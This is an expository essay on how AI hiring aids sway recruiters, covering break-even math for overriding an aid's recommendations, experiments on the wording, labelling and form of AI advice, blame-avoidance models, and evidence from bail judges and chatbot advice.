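A recruiter who catches an aid's errors will usually overturn some of its correct recommendations too. Suppose an aid recommends hiring or rejecting each of 100 applicants and is wrong about ten. A recruiter who always follows it makes 90 correct decisions. Another catches five of the errors but also overturns some of the 90 correct recommendations.

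| How the person uses the aid | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows it | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Overturns few correct outputs | 5 | 2 | 93 |
| Breaks even | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Overturns many correct outputs | 5 | 9 | 86 |

If she wrongly overturns five of the 90 correct outputs, or about 5.6%, she loses the whole benefit of catching half the errors. If she overturns more than five, she does worse than someone who never reads the files.

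In general, she breaks even when

$$f = \frac{c\,e}{1-e}$$

- $e$ is the share of outputs that are wrong.
- $c$ is the share of those errors that she catches.
- $f$ is the share of correct outputs that she overturns.

The more accurate an aid is, the fewer of its correct outputs a recruiter can overturn before she becomes less accurate than the aid alone. If she catches half the errors, she can overturn up to 12.5% of the correct outputs from an aid that is wrong about 20 applicants in 100, but only about 2% from one that is wrong about four.

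People in McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring game were almost exactly as accurate with the Predictive algorithm's recommendations as the algorithm was alone. The algorithm was wrong about 24% of applicants. The published averages imply that people caught about 41% of its errors and overturned about 13% of its correct recommendations.

Overconfidence could push managers past the break-even point. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler found that managers were overconfident on average. Feedback on how well they had hired made them more willing to use an algorithm, but an explanation of how the algorithm worked did not. Thiele and colleagues found no such effect of feedback, but they measured how closely people followed a formula they already had, not whether people preferred to use one.

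The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious and doesn't account for who suffers from them. Suppose 20 of the 100 applicants belong to a minority, and all ten of the aid's errors are rejections of good minority applicants. A recruiter who always follows the aid judges 50% of minority applicants and 100% of the others correctly. If she instead catches five of these errors but wrongly overturns five outputs for other applicants, she judges 75% of minority applicants and 94% of the others correctly. Total accuracy is 90% in both cases, so an employer who looks only at the total would see no benefit from her changes.

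Employers could estimate how many errors their recruiters catch by occasionally adding made-up applications where the aid's output contains known mistakes, much as Kupfer and colleagues did. They should also add some where the output is correct, because a recruiter who overturned every recommendation would catch all the planted mistakes.

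## Whether the wording and form of the output change the pull

Labeling a score "for reference only" is much cheaper than building a better aid or giving recruiters more time, but it may not make managers treat the score as one input among several. No hiring experiment seems to have tested this directly by giving people the same output and varying only whether the screen calls it a reference, a recommendation or a decision. The gap extends beyond hiring. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people change their beliefs after an AI's recommendation, lists wording as something future experiments could vary.

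### An instruction or a description

The closest test of wording, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), compared advice that tells people what to do with advice that describes what an AI found. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose whether to send medical help or call the police, and the instructions advised calling the police only if the man might turn violent.

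Some participants read that the AI thought they should call the police. Others read that it had flagged the call for risk of violence. About half of each group got advice from a biased AI, which suggested the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. The table shows how much the AI's suggestion changed the odds that people called the police. A ratio of 1 means the suggestion made no difference.

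| AI | Clinicians: instruction | Clinicians: flag | Non-experts: instruction | Non-experts: flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 2.74 | 1.57 | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Biased | 2.82 | 0.87 | 3.82 | 0.99 |

Suppose a clinician would have called the police in 30% of cases without the AI's suggestion. With a ratio of 2.82, she would call them in 55% of cases, and with a ratio of 1.57, in 40%. All four ratios for instructions are statistically significant, but 1.57 is the only significant ratio for flags.

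People who worked without an AI showed no significant racial or religious bias. With instructions from the biased AI, the odds that they called the police were about 1.5 to 1.7 times as high for African-American or Muslim men as for others. With flags instead of instructions, there was no significant difference. Adam and colleagues conclude that descriptive wording lets people keep their own unbiased judgement. A rough check using the published confidence intervals suggests that the two wordings differed in how much bias they produced against Muslim men, among both clinicians and non-experts, but that the difference for African-American men could be due to chance.

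The flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased AI, which non-experts barely responded to. So descriptive wording could protect an employer from a bad aid but also greatly reduce the benefit of a good one.

This experiment changed the content of the advice as well as its tone. When the AI detected no risk of violence, people in the instruction groups read a recommendation to send medical help, while people in the flag groups saw no flag. A flag identifies a risk without recommending what to do about it. The equivalent in hiring would be replacing "reject" with "low conscientiousness score". Adding "for reference only" to "reject" is a much smaller change and might have a much smaller effect.

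### Success, failure and a name for the AI

Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, varied the wording of a prediction in a hiring task. The 749 participants from Prolific saw each student's grades and work experience, along with an AI's estimate, and decided whether to invite the student for a job interview. For the same student, one group might read "80% probability of success", another "20% probability of failure", and a third both figures in a table. Participants practised on five students and then judged another ten.

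The wording had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI. Agreement was 1.2 percentage points higher with the success wording than with the table, and 1.0 points lower with the failure wording. An effect of more than about four points is unlikely, given the published statistics.

However, agreement is a poor measure of this effect. If the word "success" makes people more generous, they will invite more students of every kind. They will then agree with the AI more often about students it favours and less often about students it doesn't, and the two changes could cancel out. The share of students each group invited would be a better measure.

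Sánchez Olszewski also gave the AI different identities. Some participants got their estimates from "Maya", shown with a woman's photograph, some from a robot called ZAX-D2, and the rest from a source labeled only "AI". Among all participants, neither identity made a significant difference. Among the 360 who passed both attention checks, people agreed with Maya 4 points less often than with the unnamed AI (p = 0.039). This was the only one of 12 comparisons with a p-value below 0.05, so it is weak evidence that a human name makes people less likely to agree.

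An employer can also describe the same aid as 90% right or 10% wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment that told one group the AI's error rate and another its rate of correct recommendations. It concludes that warning people about errors makes them adopt less of an AI's bias. In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, however, a warning led people to check more without clearly improving their choices.

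### Advice from a person or an algorithm

Studies that vary the stated source of advice have found preferences in both directions. Logg, Minson and Moore's 2019 work on "algorithm appreciation" found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues had reported an aversion to algorithms.

In hiring, these labels seem to matter little. In a Lund University master's thesis, *Anchoring effects in state-of-the-art personnel selection processes*, Ruwe (2019) asked 321 people to rate excerpts from five video interviews. Participants also saw ratings, some above average and some below, that supposedly came from an AI or a hiring manager. They moved their first judgements towards these ratings by similar amounts for both sources, and their attitudes to AI made no difference. People with less hiring experience seemed to rely more on low ratings, which could matter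 for applicants the software underrates. Shu's labels also made no measurable difference to how closely people followed a score.

A label can change what people think of advice without changing what they do with it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it had an AI label, but relied on it just as much and were just as accurate. An employer who surveys managers about a new label could therefore find that their opinions changed and wrongly expect their decisions to change too.

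*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2021) offers a possible reason why earlier findings disagree. In experiments with more than 1,100 online workers, people's beliefs about whether humans or AI did better at a task affected whether they took the advice at all. Those who took it used it in much the same way, regardless of its source.

On this account, a label can change the average weight on advice by changing how many people move toward it. Suppose half of managers ignore a score and the rest move 60% of the way to it, for an average weight of 0.30. If a more credible label persuades another tenth of managers to move 60% of the way too, the average rises to 0.36. The label would make no difference in a task where people already consider both sources competent, which may explain Shu's result.

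### A number, a category or just the evidence

A recommendation to hire or reject doesn't show how strong the case is. Suppose the software prints "reject" whenever it estimates an applicant's chance of failing at more than 50%. The manager has a fact about the applicant that the software doesn't use, and this fact is four times as likely to be true of a good applicant as of a bad one. If the software's estimate is 51%, her information lowers the chance of failure to about 21%, and she should probably hire. If the estimate is 95%, the chance is still about 83%. She can't tell which case she is facing when the screen shows only "reject".

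*Learning from an Unknown DGP* suggests that when people can't see how the algorithm works, they may not treat such advice as evidence whose strength they know. An accurate probability would help. But a category can still pull people's predictions even when they see the number behind it, as the red triangle did in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment.

Software could also present the evidence without a recommendation. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this with word puzzles. Their 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. A control group had no AI. Three groups got a recommendation. One got it alone, one got it with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one got it with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but got no recommendation. The AI's outputs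 were 70% accurate.

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. To see whether the kinds of mistake differed, Benk and Miller measured how much evidence people required before they accepted a theme. Their measure is

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

- $H$ is the share of real themes that people accept.
- $F$ is the share of false themes that people accept.
- $Z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

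A lower $c$ means that people accept themes on weaker evidence. Compared with the control group, $c$ was 0.19 lower among people who got only a recommendation, 0.34 lower among those who also got an explanation, and 0.21 lower among those who also got the tools. It was 0.09 lower among people who got evidence without a recommendation, but that difference was not significant.

A shift of 0.34 can change which mistakes a manager makes while barely changing her accuracy. Suppose she accepts 50% of good applicants and 16% of bad ones. If her threshold falls by 0.34 and she is no better at telling them apart, she accepts 63% of the good ones and 25% of the bad ones. With equal numbers of each, her accuracy rises only from 67% to 69%, but she makes many more bad hires.

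The lower threshold that Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias" isn't necessarily worse. The control group was very reluctant to accept themes, so the recommendations may have moved people towards a better balance. The difference between a bare recommendation and evidence alone is also uncertain, since at 0.10 it is less than twice its standard error. The shift among people who got a recommendation with an explanation was larger and is harder to dismiss, which suggests that explanations can make people easier to convince without improving their judgment. Hiring experiments also haven't shown that explanations reliably help people reject an AI's wrong advice.

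### When a recommendation makes a mistake cost more

A recommendation can influence a manager even if she thinks it is wrong, because she may suffer more for a mistake made against it. In a hiring version of McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the highest chance of failure she will accept is

$$p = \frac{c_r}{c_r + c_h + \Delta}$$

- $c_r$ is the cost of rejecting a good applicant.
- $c_h$ is the cost of hiring a bad one.
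- $\Delta$ is her extra loss if she hires a bad applicant whom the software recommended rejecting. It is zero when the software made no such recommendation.

If both losses are 1 and there is no extra loss, her limit is 1/2. An extra loss of 1, as in the earlier example of a boss who blames her twice as much, lowers the limit to 1/3.

One of the two reasons McLaughlin and Spiess suggest for an extra loss is that a manager can explain a bad hire more easily if the software approved of it. She is less likely to get into trouble for rejecting a good applicant, because nobody sees how well that person would have performed. Recommendations to reject should therefore influence her more than recommendations to hire.

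The other reason is psychological and applies even if the manager has no boss. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If the recommendation sets the reference point and the manager weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains, the extra loss is $(\lambda - 1)c_h$. With λ = 2 and $c_h$ = 1, her extra loss is again 1.

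An example from McLaughlin and Spiess, adapted to hiring, shows how much this can matter. The manager notices some warning signs about each applicant, and the software detects others. Each set of signs adds up to a score, and the two scores are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. An applicant fails if the scores total 1 or more. The manager and the software each have only their own score, so either would be wrong about 25% of applicants when deciding alone.

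Now the software recommends rejecting everyone it scores above 0.5, and the manager combines this advice with what she knows. The table's figures are derived from the model. "Good applicants rescued" are those the software recommends rejecting but the manager hires anyway. In the last column, the software gives no recommendation for the middle third of its scores.

| Extra loss | Good applicants rescued | Wrong decisions: hire or reject | Wrong decisions: hire, reject or no recommendation |
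|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 56% | 13.2% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 19% | 16.5% | 10.1% |

Without the extra loss, the advice halves the manager's mistakes. As the extra loss grows, she rescues fewer good applicants because she stops acting on what she knows. She still does better in this example than she would alone. But McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can be worse than none when the manager knows much more than the software and the penalty for ignoring the recommendation is severe.

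They propose that software should recommend rejection less often when managers are afraid to overrule it. In the example with an extra loss of 8, raising the software's cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.62 reduces mistakes from 16.5% to 15.5%. Making no recommendation for the middle third helps more, partly because the manager can then infer that the software's score is neither high nor low, which is useful even when she has no extra loss. She also avoids the penalty in those cases. This works only if she understands what a missing recommendation means, and if nobody blames her for decisions made without one.

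McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring game gives mixed evidence on whether people are more accurate when an algorithm gives no output for some applicants. They were more accurate with the Triage algorithm, which did this, than with the Predictive one, but slightly less accurate with Complementary Triage than with the Complementary algorithm. Participants had no boss who might blame them, so the game couldn't show whether withholding output makes managers less afraid to use their own judgement.

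The model also applies to software that shows only a score, because a manager may read a high risk of failure as advice to reject. Printing "reject" beside a full risk score would give her no new information and could make her more afraid to disagree. Hiding middling scores would withhold information she could use, so according to the model, an employer should expect it to help only when the penalty for disagreeing distorts decisions enough to justify that loss.

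A label such as "for reference" would matter here only if it reduced the penalty. If a manager's boss still asks why she hired someone with a poor score, she has the same reason to follow it as before. Some employers also impose a cost on every departure, right or wrong, by requiring a written explanation. In an extension of the model, this cost is subtracted from $c_r$, and the limit becomes

$$p = \frac{c_r - d}{c_r + c_h}$$

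where $d$ is the cost of departing from a recommendation to reject. With both other costs at 1, a $d$ of 0.5 lowers the manager's limit to 25%. If $d$ is above 1, she will reject even an applicant she knows is good, because explaining the decision costs her more than losing the applicant.

The best evidence that recommendations influence people partly by protecting them from blame comes from courts. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares judges' bail decisions with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright finds this consistent with recommendations protecting judges from blame when a decision goes wrong. But a recommendation could also influence judges by showing them what level of risk policymakers consider acceptable.

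*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* studies judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, they became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards they returned to normal. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The judges are unlikely to have briefly learned something new about the algorithm, so fear of public criticism is a better explanation. But some may have wanted to look tough and would have detained more high-risk defendants even without a recommendation. Managers answer to a boss rather than to voters, so the effect on hiring could be smaller.

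### Asking a chatbot about an applicant

A manager can also give a chatbot an applicant's CV and ask whether to interview them. The chatbot may give a recommendation with reasons, and she can question both. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?*, most research on AI-assisted decisions examines a single prediction that people accept or override. In a conversation, the AI can also answer objections, compare options and restate its position. Earlier studies that the paper reviews suggest that such conversations can help people rely on AI more appropriately than a fixed explanation does, but can also lead them to rely on it too much when it is wrong.

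Adding reasons doesn't always increase the pull. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) tested pension investment recommendations on 400 people. Participants who got a rationale from GPT ended up slightly closer to the recommended portfolio, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who started far from the recommendation mostly stayed far from it, and about 0.93 of each extra unit of starting distance remained at the end. If participants hardly moved towards the advice, the rationale had little pull to strengthen. A manager with no firm view of an applicant might respond more.

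*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less. Suppose a manager is unimpressed by an applicant's interview, and a chatbot advises against hiring because of a two-year gap in the CV. She may accept this as confirmation without finding out that the applicant was on parental leave. She would then be more certain for a bad reason, but a measure of pull would barely detect the problem because her prediction wouldn't have changed much.

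The manager could ask the chatbot for the evidence on both sides instead of a recommendation. In Benk and Miller's puzzles, people with this kind of help kept a threshold close to that of people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation. The same difference in hiring would add about 13 minutes to a batch of 40 files. The extra time may be worthwhile if she knows things the chatbot doesn't, but otherwise she may gain little from it.

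### The same assessment as a reference and a verdict

An employer could present the formula's prediction for the applicant in the first example as a reference (the range is made up):

> For reference, the applicant's predicted performance is 70 out of 100, with a likely range of 50 to 90. The scores for cognitive ability (80) and conscientiousness (70) account for most of this prediction. The only other information it uses is the interview score (45).

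The employer could also present it as a verdict:

> Decision: hire. Predicted performance: 70 out of 100. Managers who want to overrule this decision must explain why in writing.

These versions differ in several ways, and researchers have studied some of them much more than others.

| Reference | Verdict | Evidence on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The label "for reference" | The label "decision" | No known hiring experiment varies only this |
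| Describes a prediction | Names an action | Adam and colleagues found a weaker pull from descriptions, outside hiring |
| Gives a range | Gives only one number | Shu compared precise and rounded numbers in a hiring task, but not ranges |
| Gives reasons | Gives no reasons | Hiring experiments haven't shown that reasons reliably help people reject wrong advice |
| No cost for disagreeing | Written explanation required | McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts a stronger pull from the verdict; the evidence on blame comes from courts |

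An employer that compared these two versions could learn which one pulls predictions more strongly, but not why. To test the label's effect, the employer would have to change only the opening words and keep the same rules for disagreeing.
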